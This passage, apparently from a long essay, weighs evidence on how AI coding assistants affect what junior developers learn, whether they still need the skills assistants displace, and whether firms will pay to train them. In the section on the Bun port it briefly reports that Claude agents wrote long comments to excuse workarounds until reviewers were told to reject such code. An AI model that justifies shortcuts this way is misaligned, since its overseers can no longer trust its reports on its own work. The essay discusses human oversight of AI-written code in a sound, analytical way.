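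| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had the AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the group without AI. People who favour guided access will conclude that juniors can keep using the assistant and learn just as much, provided they ask for explanations.

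The table can't establish that, because participants chose how to use the assistant. A developer who asks how Trio handles a slow task may be more curious than one who pastes in the instructions, or may already know more about the subject. Either would raise the quiz score, even if asking the question taught the developer nothing. Comparing the best half of one group with the whole of the other is also unfair, since the group without AI had strong and weak members too. The 86% comes from two people. Anthropic itself says the analysis doesn't show that the patterns caused the scores.

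Studies of students give reason to take this objection seriously. *Unpacking Vibe Coding* (2026) compared how strong and weak programming students used AI, and found that the strongest explored a problem and worked towards understanding it over several rounds. Stronger students may simply use AI better. The way students ask for help also doesn't always show up in their marks. In *AI-Assisted Help-Seeking Trajectories in Programming Education from an SRL-Informed Perspective* (2026), five patterns of asking for help were more clearly related to how many times students submitted code than to their scores.

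The popular compromise of making juniors retype AI-written code would probably slow them down without teaching them much. In the trial, people who typed out the assistant's code by hand took longer than those who pasted it in, but scored about the same on the quiz.

### University beginners, two days later

In October 2026, a study of real beginners attracted attention among engineering managers. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) tested computer science students at the University of New South Wales who were taking or had recently finished their first programming course. They analysed results from 55 students, who each had 30 minutes to complete three short programs in C. One group could use ChatGPT with GPT-4.5, and the other could use Google with its AI features turned off.

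The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the programs and the Google group 69%. Both groups then answered ten questions about the work without seeing their code, and the ChatGPT group scored 41% and the Google group 53%. Two days later, the groups scored 39% and 52% on the same questions.

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI-coding tools could be breaking the junior engineer pipeline*, reports that the AI users retained far less knowledge. More accurately, they learned less initially, because both groups forgot at about the same rate. Both quizzes used the same questions, so practice from the first may have helped participants remember the answers and hidden some forgetting.

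Some questions tested general programming, and others asked about the student's own program. The first question asked for a line of code the student had submitted minutes earlier. In the Google group, 85% recalled one accurately, compared with 48% of the ChatGPT group. A junior who can't remember any of the delivery fix two days later will struggle when the reviewer asks about vouchers, even though employers don't need juniors to recite their code.

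The study also tried to measure cognitive offloading directly. Both groups rated the later tasks as harder, but the Google group's mental-effort ratings rose by over a point more than the ChatGPT group's on a nine-point scale, as one would expect if the ChatGPT group was offloading some of its thinking. Eye-tracking and heart-rate sensors showed no clear difference, though the researchers had to discard so much of the heart data that we can conclude very little from this. The ChatGPT group regarded 45% of the submitted code as their own, compared with 81% for the Google group.

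Of the 29 students with ChatGPT, 15 pasted in the instructions or starter code and accepted what came back. The other 14 wrote code themselves and used ChatGPT to check or debug it. Bergh and Vassar don't give separate quiz scores for these two groups, so the study doesn't show whether the second group avoided the loss.

### What happens to the time saved

The students with ChatGPT also spent less time on the work, averaging 16.4 minutes against the Google group's 24.1. Three of the ChatGPT students finished the hardest task in under a minute. The Google group may have remembered more just because it spent longer with the material.

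*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) removed most of that difference and got the opposite result. It gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as carbon capture or gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half the sessions allowed AI, and about 70% of the students in those sessions used it. Students who were allowed AI and those who weren't spent the same time on average. Those who had been allowed it scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test without AI straight afterwards than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later, they were still 3.9 points ahead and wrote better essays without AI.

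These students spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching. Most of the AI users (61%) mainly worked with ChatGPT, for instance by having it explain concepts. Only 9% mainly had it write for them, and they handed in better essays on the day but had lost that advantage a week later. As in the Trio trial, students chose how to use the tool, so the comparison between types of user is weak, much weaker than the comparison between the groups as a whole.

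Time alone can't explain the conflicting results, because the AI group in the Trio trial worked nearly as long as the other group but learned less. The subject probably matters. A student can learn about carbon capture by reading a good explanation, and writing the essay mainly shows what they know. Programming may be different if, as Plant argues, developers learn by getting code wrong and finding out why.

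At work, a junior who uses an assistant may nearly make up for the lost learning by spending the saved afternoon reading the code around the delivery bug, but probably won't if the next ticket takes up that time.

### Hints instead of answers

Employers can control what the tool does but not how curious a junior is, so experiments that change the tool are better evidence for a guided-access policy than the table of six patterns.

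The best-known study is by Bastani and colleagues (2025), in Turkish high-school mathematics classes. One version of the assistant was a plain chatbot. Contractor and Reyes describe the other as using the same kind of model, GPT-4, with safeguards that made it give teacher-designed hints instead of direct solutions. Pupils who had practised with the plain chatbot did worse once they had to work without it, and the hints prevented most of that harm. The result suggests that a well-designed tutor can help pupils practise with little harm to their learning, but not that they learn more than classmates who practise alone.

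Guided tools have also outperformed plain assistants in adult learning. In *AI Cosmos* (2026), users of a system built around guided practice learned more in a session than users of an ordinary assistant, by 0.56 standard deviations (plausible range 0.10 to 1.05). The system's advantage over an assistant told to act as a teacher was smaller and could have been due to chance. This should interest employers because they can instruct an existing assistant to teach at almost no cost.

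Making help slightly harder to get may also affect how much juniors learn. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people asked the AI for more help when it was easier to get. Those who asked for help did worse after the researchers took the AI away, though the number of requests mattered less than how much reasoning people still did for themselves. Logic puzzles are very different from software development, and those who asked for help may have been weaker at puzzles to begin with. Still, an assistant built into the editor makes help about as easy to get as it can be, which may encourage juniors to ask sooner.

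### When an agent writes the code

All of these assistants answered questions in a chat. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more, because writing a question makes people think about the problem and using an agent requires less of them. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested an agent with 54 computer science students, who had been coding for about five years on average.

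Each student had up to 50 minutes to build a web version of a game like noughts and crosses. A random half had an agent that edited their files directly. The others had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only general examples of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt everything themselves. Afterwards, all the students answered 12 questions about their own code, such as which functions it contained and what would happen if a particular line changed. In a second task, they all added features to their game with only the restricted chatbot to help.

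Students with the agent built more accurate games in less time. But they understood their code much less well, scoring more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions. On the second task, the two groups did about equally well. The analysis suggests that the agent users' better starting code offset their weaker understanding of it. Among students whose first games had been equally good, those who had used the agent did worse on the second task.

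A manager who looked only at the second task would see no problem. The first task wouldn't show who knew what either, because students who had scored badly on a test of web programming used the agent to build games as accurate as those built by students who had scored well. The students who had scored well still did better on the questions about the code. This supports having juniors explain their changes in review.

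Students who reviewed the agent's changes tended to understand them better. The seven who accepted changes file by file averaged 78% on the questions, while the six who sent another prompt without reviewing the last changes averaged 62%. The file-by-file reviewers also knew slightly more about web programming beforehand, and even they scored below the chatbot group's average. The six who asked the agent to explain the code averaged only 64%, whereas in the Trio trial the people who asked for explanations did best. Perhaps some students ask for an explanation because they are curious and others because they are lost. These conflicting results are a reason not to base a policy on groups of two to seven people.

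Balepur and colleagues point out that they measured whether people understood their own code, not whether they had gained a skill they could use elsewhere. The trial compared the agent with a deliberately limited chatbot, so it doesn't show how the agent users would have compared with people who had no AI. The agent also ran on GPT-4.1, which is far behind the models of late 2026. A newer agent would explain its work better but leave less for the student to do, and nobody has measured which of those matters more.

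### Juniors who think they have understood

Research by Prather and colleagues suggests that some juniors don't know when they have missed something, so they may not go back and learn it. According to Bergh and Vassar's summary of this line of work, stronger students tend to question an AI's suggestions and fit them into their own reasoning, while struggling students are more likely to accept them uncritically and come to depend on them. Users may also believe they understand more than they do.

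This makes it risky to leave the decision to the junior. The interns and juniors whom Bastos and Ribeiro interviewed said they mostly use AI for work whose results they can check. One said, "I only use AI for things I already know how to do". A junior who followed this sensible rule wouldn't have used an assistant to learn Trio. But juniors can only follow it if they know what they can check, and those with the weakest grasp of the code are probably the worst judges of that.

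Some AI users don't have this false sense of competence, though. In the Trio trial, people without AI correctly said they had learned more, and some AI users admitted they had been "lazy" or still had gaps. The students who built games with an agent recognised that they understood their code less well, but preferred the agent anyway. One rarely reviewed the agent's changes despite expecting this to be "detrimental in the long run". A warning about learning less would add nothing for people like that, because they already know it and have a task to finish.

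### Trials that found no difference

Several studies have looked for a loss of learning and not found one. *It's Complicated* (2026) describes a controlled study of 69 beginners aged 10 to 17, some of whom practised writing code with an AI code generator. On tests taken without the generator, immediately after practice and a week later, this group's overall scores did not differ significantly from those of the beginners who had practised without it.

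Gardella and colleagues compared students who worked with GitHub Copilot with students who worked with a human partner. According to *Clearing the Fog of War* (2026), the Copilot users did better on the task, but an individual test a week later showed no significant difference. The comparison is relevant to juniors because their alternative to an assistant is often a colleague, though a good senior developer would presumably teach them more than a fellow student would. Bergh and Vassar also cite an analysis that pooled many studies of programming education. Students with AI worked faster and scored higher on their tasks, but showed no significant advantage in learning.

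These results count against the strongest claims on both sides, that assistants always badly damage beginners' learning or that they are excellent teachers. The study of 69 children found no sign of such damage, and the pooled analysis found no learning advantage. The results don't show that assistants are harmless, because a small study can easily miss a moderate effect. With 26 people in each group, even the Trio trial would probably have missed a gap half as large as the one it found.

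Small studies can also exaggerate effects. In Shen and Tamkin's last pilot, which had only 20 people, the gap in quiz scores was 1.7 standard deviations, more than twice the gap in the main trial. A larger repeat of the main trial might well find an even smaller gap.

In studies of short-term learning, people who let an assistant write code that is new to them often understand less of it than if they had written it themselves, and good output can hide this. Limiting the assistant to hints seems to avoid much of the loss. Asking it for explanations may do the same, but the evidence for that is weaker. No trial shows how large the loss is for juniors at work, where they return to the same code and may have to explain it to a colleague.

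### No study has followed juniors for a year

None of these studies measures how good juniors are after one or two years, which is what an organisation choosing a policy cares about. The Trio quiz came minutes after the tasks, and the longest delay in the other experiments was about a week.

In the longest experiment with programming students, Jošt and colleagues followed 32 undergraduates for ten weeks as they learned React, a tool for building web pages, and found that those who relied more on AI acquired less skill. Farrag cites this as evidence that the harm appears within weeks. It may be, but students who were struggling with React had more reason to turn to AI, which would produce the same correlation.

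Records that cover several years have a similar weakness. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) finds that competitive programmers' practice style changed between older and newer groups of users, in a direction consistent with AI-assisted practice. The paper states that this doesn't show AI caused the change, and it relies on the Trio trial for evidence of cause.

*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) compared the work of 669 developers before and after they began using agents, with 228 developers on projects without agents as a check. Their coding effort stayed stable and their testing improved slightly. Their reviews became faster and less detailed, but so did reviews on the projects without agents. The clearest change was that pull request descriptions grew by 77%, though an agent may have written many of them. The study provides some evidence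 against the idea that developers stop trying once they have an agent, but little evidence about skill and even less about juniors.

In the trial closest to what employers need, patent lawyers performed better when working without AI after they had used it for three months. But Contractor and Reyes, citing what appears to be the same trial, report that only the senior lawyers improved. If the same is true in software, an assistant could widen the gap between senior and junior developers even if it harms nobody.

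A comparable trial with junior developers would be difficult to run. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had to rethink its studies of developers' speed because more and more developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. Going without an assistant for a year is much more to ask than going without one for a single task, as in those studies, and the juniors who agreed to it might be unusual.

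Without such a trial, the short experiments could understate or overstate how much learning juniors lose. They could understate it because small gaps might add up. A junior who never understood how the shop charges for delivery will find the invoicing program harder too, and will have more reason to hand it to the agent. They could overstate it because the Trio trial gave everyone the same two tasks, while a junior with an assistant gets through more of them. If AI raised a junior's output by 27%, as it did for engineers below senior rank at He's firm, and the junior learned a quarter less from each task (a crude reading of the Trio scores), the junior would learn only about 5% less over a year. That estimate assumes the extra tasks teach as much as the first ones, which no experiment has tested.

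## Whether developers will still need the skills that assistants displace

Learning less from each task matters only if employers will still want the skills that juniors didn't learn. A junior hired in December 2026 will probably take about five years to become a senior, and by then AI agents may do much of what seniors do now.

### Another step away from the machine

Programmers have given up low-level skills before. Early programmers flipped switches or wrote assembly language, which spells out individual instructions for the processor, and they managed the computer's memory by hand. Later languages automated most of this work. People who expect hand-coding to decline in the same way think plain English is becoming the next programming language.

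Some engineers at Anthropic think developers may no longer need the skills that assistants displace. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them in August 2025. One said their software engineering skills had declined but could come back if needed, "and I just don't need them anymore!" Another thought that worrying about getting rusty made sense only if coding would one day go back to how it used to be. A third advised newcomers to get good at having AI write code and to study higher-level concepts.

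The evidence for their view has since strengthened. Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to the company's stock-market filing. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that engineers contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. One employee quoted by The Decoder had written no code for about five months. Anthropic sells Claude, and it has said that an earlier eightfold rise in code volume almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Even so, typing code is clearly now a small part of the job there.

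Anthropic's engineers may still need to know as much as before. The 90% figure covers only writing the code, not deciding what to build or whether to accept the result. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, says that a company in this position usually needs just as many engineers. In Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* (2026), he says they can edit the code, write the hardest 10% or supervise a group of models. Most junior developers would find any of these tasks difficult.

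The comparison with older languages also has a weakness. A compiler, the program that turns code into machine instructions, follows a published definition, so developers rarely have to check its output. But an agent has to interpret a request that may be ambiguous.

### What Jarred Sumner knew before the port

The best-known example of one person supervising a large AI project is the port of Bun, a tool for building and running JavaScript programs. Bun was written in Zig, a language that leaves memory management to the programmer, and its developers repeatedly had to fix crashes and memory leaks. In May 2026, its creator, Jarred Sumner, had Claude translate about 535,000 lines into Rust, whose compiler rejects many memory-management mistakes. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the work took 11 days, used up to 64 copies of Claude at a time, and cost about $165,000 at public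 prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year. Sumner works at Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in 2025.

He had written the first version of Bun himself in a year, without AI, starting with a line-by-line translation of a similar program. That taught him to port everything at once instead of piece by piece. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. For most of the 11 days he monitored the agents' output. When the agents started writing long comments to excuse workarounds, he told the AI reviewers to reject any code that needed such a comment. A beginner probably wouldn't have known to give that instruction.

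Gergely writes in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that to repeat the rewrite elsewhere, a company needs a motivated engineer who knows the codebase very well and an extremely robust set of tests. Bun's tests make about a million checks. They are written in TypeScript, a different language from both the old and new programs, so the same tests could check both.

In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, recalls that about five years ago Sumner was jumping into problems he wasn't yet equipped to solve, getting mediocre results and learning a great deal. Supporters of competence-first policies want juniors to have the same experience. But anyone senior enough to supervise a port like Bun's in 2026 learned to program before agents existed, so we can't tell from this case whether someone could learn enough in another way.

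### The paradox of supervision

The phrase "paradox of supervision" seems to have entered this debate with the study of Anthropic's staff, although the worry about automation behind it is older. The argument has three premises:

1. Developers have to supervise AI to use it effectively and safely.
2. Supervising it takes coding skill.
3. Relying heavily on AI can weaken that skill, or stop it from forming.

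If all three are true, the developers who rely on AI most will become the least able to supervise it. Plant's case for withholding assistants from beginners rests on similar premises, but the paradox applies to experienced developers too. In the conference talk *The Ladder is Missing Rungs*, Allan (2026) applies it to the whole trade, which will need people to oversee autonomous systems but may not be training those people.

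Anthropic's engineers disagreed mainly about the third premise. One thought that testing ideas faster had accelerated their learning. Others had noticed some loss of skill, and some occasionally solve a problem without AI to stay in practice. One said that when Claude finds a bug immediately, developers miss what they would have learned about the system while searching for it, even from documents and code that turned out to be irrelevant to the bug.

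The argument that lost skills can be regained applies only to people who once had them. One senior engineer said they used AI mainly when they already knew what the answer should look like, which they had learned by doing software engineering "the hard way". They thought that earlier in their career, they would have needed deliberate effort to keep improving while using AI. These opinions come from people at an AI company who volunteered for the study and weren't anonymous, so they show what the disagreement is about but can't settle it.

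### Developers who couldn't find their own code

*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026), a study of developers in Bangladesh, tests the second and third premises more directly. The researchers surveyed 116 users of AI assistants, mostly software engineers, recruited through professional networks and Facebook groups. They also watched 14 developers from their own network build a small web application with their usual AI tools. Partway through each session, which lasted up to an hour, they asked the developer to explain, fix or change part of the application, and they interviewed the developer afterwards.

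Developers who had written the important code themselves went straight to the right file. Two others had typed almost nothing but were just as quick, because their teams' standing instructions made the agent organise the code in a way they already knew. Three couldn't find the code.

The researchers conclude that understanding depended on writing the code, reading it deliberately or knowing the team's conventions, and not on seniority. Their list of participants gives some reason to doubt the claim about seniority. Only five of the 14 developers were juniors (interns, recent graduates and people with under a year's experience), yet all three who couldn't find the critical code were juniors. One of the other two juniors had written that code and found it immediately. The group is too small to prove anything, but experienced developers seem to have been better able than juniors to understand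 code they hadn't written.

In the survey, all but one respondent had accepted AI-generated code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. People who said they read such code carefully reported fewer of these bugs (a correlation of −0.53, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). About a tenth of those with up to seven years of programming experience said they thoroughly read every line before running it, compared with about half of those with eight years or more. Careful people may also avoid bugs for other reasons, and all the answers are self-reported. But they suggest that juniors won't learn to read code carefully just by spending a few years in the job.

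### Juniors who use AI where they can check it

Junior developers might avoid the paradox by using AI only for work they can check. Bastos and Ribeiro heard this rule in video interviews with 13 Brazilian interns and juniors, who had between four months' and about two years' experience. Whether they could check the work usually mattered more to them than the deadline or the difficulty of the task. They used AI for page layouts, tests and simple data operations, but avoided it for architecture and business rules.

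One junior who broke the rule let AI write a business rule for a financial project without understanding it. The client noticed the mistake, and the team had to roll back operations.

A junior who followed the rule strictly would do by hand the work they couldn't yet judge, and so would keep learning. Their skill at checking would also determine how much they could safely delegate. But the participants' habits don't entirely fit the rule. They also used AI to debug, read existing code and deal with libraries they considered not worth studying, all of which can be ways of avoiding something unfamiliar. Nearly all said that AI makes people dependent, and nearly all denied that this had happened to them. The interviews are therefore better evidence of what juniors think they should do than of what they do when a deadline is close.

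Participants in Bastos and Ribeiro's study said that AI made learning shallower and that employers now value judging code more than writing it. Junior developers used to learn that judgement by writing code, but now they have to show it earlier and with less practice, a problem Bastos and Ribeiro call a "formative paradox".

### Which skills are losing value

"Coding skill" in the second premise covers several abilities, and assistants affect some more than others. These studies measure what developers say and do, not what employers will pay for each skill.

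Remembering syntax is the skill most clearly losing value. In 12 of the 13 Brazilian interviews, questions about syntax and libraries no longer reached senior colleagues because AI had answered them. But knowing what the code does still matters. The Bun port introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed, and most came from code that looked the same in Zig and Rust but behaved differently. In one case, the Rust code worked in the developers' test version, but the released program left out a check and a necessary step inside it.

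Reading code now takes up more of some developers' time. One engineer at Anthropic estimated that over 70% of their work had become reviewing and revising code. But 42% of the staff surveyed used Claude every day to help them understand existing code, so assistants are taking over some of the reading too. Sumner couldn't carefully read a million new lines, so he compared many parts with the original and checked that the AI reviewers were catching differences. As the amount of code grows, knowing which parts a person needs to read becomes more useful.

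Whether developers will still need debugging skills depends heavily on whether faults produce an error message or a failing test. During the Bun port, agents dealt with about 16,000 compiler errors, and in two days they cut the number of failing test files from 972 to 23. Skill at fixing faults like these is losing value quickly. Other faults produce no such signal. One developer surveyed in Bangladesh described an AI-generated fix that silently turned off validation of user input. Somebody has to suspect such a fault before anyone can fix it, and the AI group in the Anthropic trial fell furthest behind in debugging.

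Design skills are still valuable, but may not remain so. Developers in all three studies tended to keep important design decisions for themselves, and Sumner settled the overall approach to the port. However, the share of Claude Code sessions at Anthropic that involved design or planning rose from 1% to almost 10% between February and August 2025. Staff described the limit of what they would delegate as a "moving target", and models have improved a lot since.

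Judging requirements, or working out what the software should do, is the skill most likely to last. One of the Brazilian juniors used to ask seniors how to implement something, and now asks whether the result follows the company's rules. An agent can't apply a rule that nobody has written down, such as how the shop treats vouchers, but companies are writing down more of their rules. The Bangladeshi teams, for example, kept plans and house rules in files for their agents to read. Juniors could eventually find answers to many of their questions in those files, but someone still has to decide what the rules should be.

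### If models also do the checking

The paradox disappears if developers no longer have to supervise AI, and models already do some of the checking. In the Bun port, at least two AI reviewers examined each change and were told to look for reasons it was wrong. They saw only the change, not the reasoning of the agent that wrote it. They caught memory faults in code that had compiled without errors. Nineteen known faults is a very good result for a change of a million lines, especially as the new version also fixed 128 old bugs.

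Anthropic also tested an AI reviewer on the bugs behind past outages of its chat service, and it caught about a third of them, according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says 80% of its production code is Claude-written*. That would be a substantial improvement, since the company's existing checks had missed these bugs. The reviewer would still have missed most of them, though newer models may do better.

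The Bun reviewers had an unusual advantage because the old program defined the right answer. Most of a junior's work has no such reference. An AI reviewer can confirm that an order of exactly £50 now gets free delivery, but if the request doesn't mention vouchers, the agents that wrote and reviewed the fix may make the same wrong assumption about them. Models will probably take over checking whether code matches the request long before they can check whether the request was right.

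Anthropic said in its filing that it did not foresee being able to use Claude safely to build successive frontier models without meaningful human oversight or understanding, Europa Press reports. A fault in an online shop is much less dangerous than one in a frontier model, so an ordinary software company might reasonably stop checking code by hand sooner.

If that happens within five years, a junior who spends 18 months coding by hand will have trained for work that agents do and check. They would gain more from learning the business, talking to customers, and writing precise requests and tests. Open access would be the better policy, provided the junior got that experience. Some people would still have to investigate faults that every AI reviewer had missed. This could become a specialism like memory management, which most JavaScript developers never think about because people like Bun's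 team do it for them.

If AI reviewers remain good but unreliable, fewer faults will reach a human, and those that do will be harder to find. A junior who has only approved agents' work will be badly prepared to find them, and the company can't fix that quickly because debugging experience takes years to build. By comparison, an afternoon a week of unaided work is a small loss if it later proves unnecessary.

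Nobody knows how reliable the reviewers will become, so that seems a reasonable precaution, as long as the practice focuses on the skills most likely to last. Giving juniors a program that passes all its tests but mishandles vouchers would test whether they can read code, find a silent fault and question the requirement, whereas asking them to write a function from memory mostly tests syntax.

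## Whether it pays a firm to train juniors

An afternoon a week of unaided work may protect the profession at little expense, but the benefit may go to a different firm from the one that pays for it. Junior developers change jobs, and those who have learned to find silent faults take that skill with them. A firm can therefore do what is best for itself and still train its juniors less than the profession needs.

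### How juniors used to pay for their training

The economist Gary Becker argued in *Human Capital* (1964) that firms won't pay for general training, which builds skills worth as much to rival employers, and that workers have to pay for it themselves. Learning to read unfamiliar code is mostly general training, while learning whether the online shop counts the £50 before or after vouchers is useful only at the shop. If a firm pays for general training and then keeps the junior's wage low to recover the cost, a rival can offer more and hire the junior away. If the firm raises the wage to match the new skill, it can't recover the cost.

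Few juniors can afford to pay for their training, so they pay by doing useful routine work for less than it is worth. *The AI Becker problem*, an essay by the economist Luis Garicano on Silicon Continent, uses law firms as an example. A firm can bill a first-year lawyer's contract reviews at $400 to $600 an hour, which covers the lawyer's salary and contributes to the cost of training. Junior developers paid for their training in the same way, by fixing small bugs and writing tests.

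Garicano worries that once AI does the routine work, juniors will have nothing left to offer a firm in return for training. The firm would then have to bear the whole cost of training and still risk losing the junior to a rival. Some payroll data already show fewer young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, though the cause is disputed.

In practice, firms pay for more general training than Becker's argument allows. Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke offered an explanation in *Why Do Firms Train?* (1998), which is cited in recent work on AI and expertise such as *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (2026). An employer knows how good its workers are, but rivals don't. Because firms try hardest to keep their best people, rivals suspect that anyone on the market is below average and offer less. The employer can then pay trained workers less than the value of what they produce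 and recover the cost of training. German data on apprentices supported this account.

The same model has two stable outcomes. In one, few people quit, outside offers are poor and firms train a lot. In the other, many people quit for ordinary reasons, so employers are less suspicious of job-seekers, outside offers improve and firms train little. Software is probably closer to the second, and technical interviews help rivals judge a developer's skill. But AI assistants might make it harder for interviewers to tell what a candidate can do alone, which would give the current employer back some of its advantage over rivals and some of its reason to train.

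### A 50% chance of staying

An invented example shows how the firm's interest and society's can differ. Suppose a firm withholds the assistant from a junior for six months and loses $12,000 of output. As a result, the junior gains extra skill worth $1,000 a month for the next 24 months, or $24,000 in all. For simplicity, the example excludes interest, and the junior either leaves after month six or stays for the whole 24 months without a raise for the extra skill.

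If p is the chance that the junior stays, the firm's expected gain is

p × $24,000 − $12,000

The firm breaks even when p is 50%. At 40% it expects to lose $2,400, so it does better to give the junior the assistant on the first day. But if the skill carries over to other employers, society gains $12,000 whether the junior stays or leaves. If the junior leaves, the benefit goes to the next employer, or to the junior as higher pay.

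Juniors leave at different times, which makes the condition look easier to meet. After the first six months, the firm can lose about 6% of those who remain each month, or roughly half in a year, and still break even.

The condition about pay is harder to meet. If the firm has to pay a junior $400 a month more to fend off rivals, its gain from a junior who stays drops to $14,400, and the chance of staying needed to break even rises to 83%. To break even, the firm can lose no more than about 1.5% of its juniors a month, or one in six a year. If the raise is $500, the firm breaks even only if every junior stays.

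The $1,000 a month is the least certain number in the example, because nobody has measured what six months of unaided practice is worth to an employer afterwards. If it is worth $500 a month, society only breaks even and the firm almost certainly loses. The example also assumes that the skill is general. If the junior mainly learned the firm's own ways of working, other employers can't use that knowledge, and when the junior leaves, society loses the $12,000 as well as the firm.

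With a cheaper form of practice, training can pay even if the junior is less likely to stay. If the junior keeps the assistant but works unaided for an afternoon a week, and this costs the firm $3,000 and preserves half of the extra skill, the firm needs only a 25% chance that the junior stays. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement called a "frontier apprenticeship", in which a firm has juniors do some of the work that AI can't yet do, without assistance, and accepts lower quality for now. The paper's model uses a single measure of AI use for both output and learning, so it probably overstates the loss of output for work just beyond the AI's abilities. An assistant that withholds solutions and makes users do their own working can protect learning with less loss of output, as in the school mathematics experiment.

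A manager who expects most juniors to leave within a year may give them open access to AI assistants even while believing that they will learn less. A policy's popularity among employers is therefore poor evidence that it trains people well.

### Whether AI raises the floor faster than the ceiling

The example treats the value of a junior's work as fixed, but AI changes it. In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo (2025) model a senior who trains a junior. The junior has no savings, so can't pay upfront, and can't be held to a promise to pay later. The senior therefore teaches gradually and profits from the junior's work in the meantime.

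In this model, AI raises the level of knowledge a junior needs to be useful, because a junior who knows less than the AI adds nothing. AI may also increase how much a fully trained person can produce. Luis Rayo describes these effects as "a race between the two" in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026).

Garicano and Rayo use what they call the expertise leverage ratio to judge whether AI makes training less profitable. In the latest version of the paper, this is the output of a fully trained graduate divided by the output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above e, about 2.718, training is certain to be at least as profitable as before AI.

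The number e comes from the way a senior would choose to spread out the teaching, which the two economists had worked out in *Relational Knowledge Transfers* (2017). A simplified version goes as follows. A fully trained junior produces Y a year, and everyone discounts the future at a rate r. The junior works unpaid until time T and then keeps everything they produce. At any earlier time t, the junior could walk out and live on what they can already do. To prevent this, the senior must hold the junior's output down to

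y(t) = Y × e^(−r(T − t))

The senior keeps this output during training, and its total value at the start is Y × T × e^(−rT). Longer training gives the senior more years of free work, but the junior has to begin at a lower level. The value is highest at T = 1/r, when the junior begins at Y/e, or about 37% of full output.

If AI is worse than a junior at that starting level, the senior can train the junior as before. If AI is better, the junior has to start at a higher level, which leaves the senior less knowledge to trade for work and so shortens the training.

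Two invented cases put the ratio on either side of the threshold:

- A trained developer produces $240,000 a year, and a novice who can just outperform the AI produces $60,000. The ratio is 4, so training is safe.
- A better AI raises the novice's figure to $120,000 and leaves the trained developer's unchanged. The ratio is 2, so the guarantee no longer applies.

In the simplified model, a drop in the ratio from e to 2 makes training 31% shorter but reduces the senior's return by only about 6%. At a ratio of 1.25, the senior loses about half the return. A ratio above e guarantees that training is viable, but training can also remain worthwhile at a lower ratio if AI has sufficiently increased what a trained developer can produce. For example, if the trained developer had produced $200,000 before AI, the senior would still earn about 13% more at a ratio of 1.25 than before AI.

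The costs of getting a newcomer started matter more as the return shrinks. In the conference slides *AI and the Future of Talent*, Garicano (2025) warns that below the threshold, the risk of collapse is greatest where these costs are high. They are considerable in software, where newcomers take months to get up to speed.

The slides, the Kellogg article and an earlier abstract by Garicano and Rayo use an older definition of the ratio, which divides the AI-assisted expert's output by what AI produces alone. The new definition divides it by the output of a novice just past the AI's level who works with the AI. The two give nearly the same answer if that novice produces barely more than the AI does. But suppose the AI alone produces $80,000, the novice with AI $100,000, and a trained developer $240,000. The old ratio is 3 and the new one is 2.4, so a firm using the old definition would wrongly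 think it had a guarantee.

Firms would struggle to measure either version of the ratio, since pull requests are a poor guide to value. The evidence from software is mixed. Agents now handle the small bugs that used to be a newcomer's first work, so more can be done without expertise. Jarred Sumner's port of Bun suggests that AI has also greatly increased what an expert can produce, at least for an exceptional engineer who knows the code. Garicano's slides include the possibility that AI gives everyone expert advice and the expert's advantage over a novice collapses. The ratio would then fall even though everyone produced more.

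The simplified model also fits software development less well than some other trades. At a discount rate of 10%, it implies ten years of unpaid training. No junior developer would give a software firm that, since juniors draw a salary from the first day and can leave with a few weeks' notice. The firm has to recover its costs quickly, so losing the early routine work probably hurts it more than the model implies.

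### What the lost training could cost the economy

Garicano and Rayo's model shows when training stops paying for the people who provide it. Ide estimates what everyone else loses, using a model of overlapping generations in which people spend one period as novices and the next as experts. In the 2025 version, novices also have ideas of their own, and each ends up with the best skill they have either learned from an expert or come up with. The stock of tacit knowledge, k, therefore changes from one generation to the next according to

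k(next) = (L + ν)^θ × k(now)

L is the amount of routine work novices do, ν is society's capacity for new ideas, and θ reflects how widely experts differ in skill. Knowledge grows only if L and ν add up to more than 1.

With Ide's illustrative values (θ = 0.5 and ν = 0), novices at first do 1.2 units of routine work and knowledge grows by 9.5% a generation. If cheaper machines cut their work to 1.05 units, growth slows to 2.5%. If machines become cheap enough to cut it to 0.75, knowledge shrinks by at least 13% a generation. The decline then reinforces itself, because novices who have less to learn from their seniors want higher wages, which makes machines even more attractive to firms.

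Firms in Ide's model automate too much for two reasons. Wages can't fall below zero, so novices can't undercut a cheap machine even when the experience would be worth paying for. And nobody takes into account the benefit to later generations, who would have learned from today's novices. Ide shows that firms would still automate too much even if novices could pay to work.

For a rough estimate of the cost, Ide derives the fall in annual growth of output per person, in percentage points:

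Δg = 100 × (1 + g) × [1 − (1 − a × x^(1/θ))^(θ/T)]

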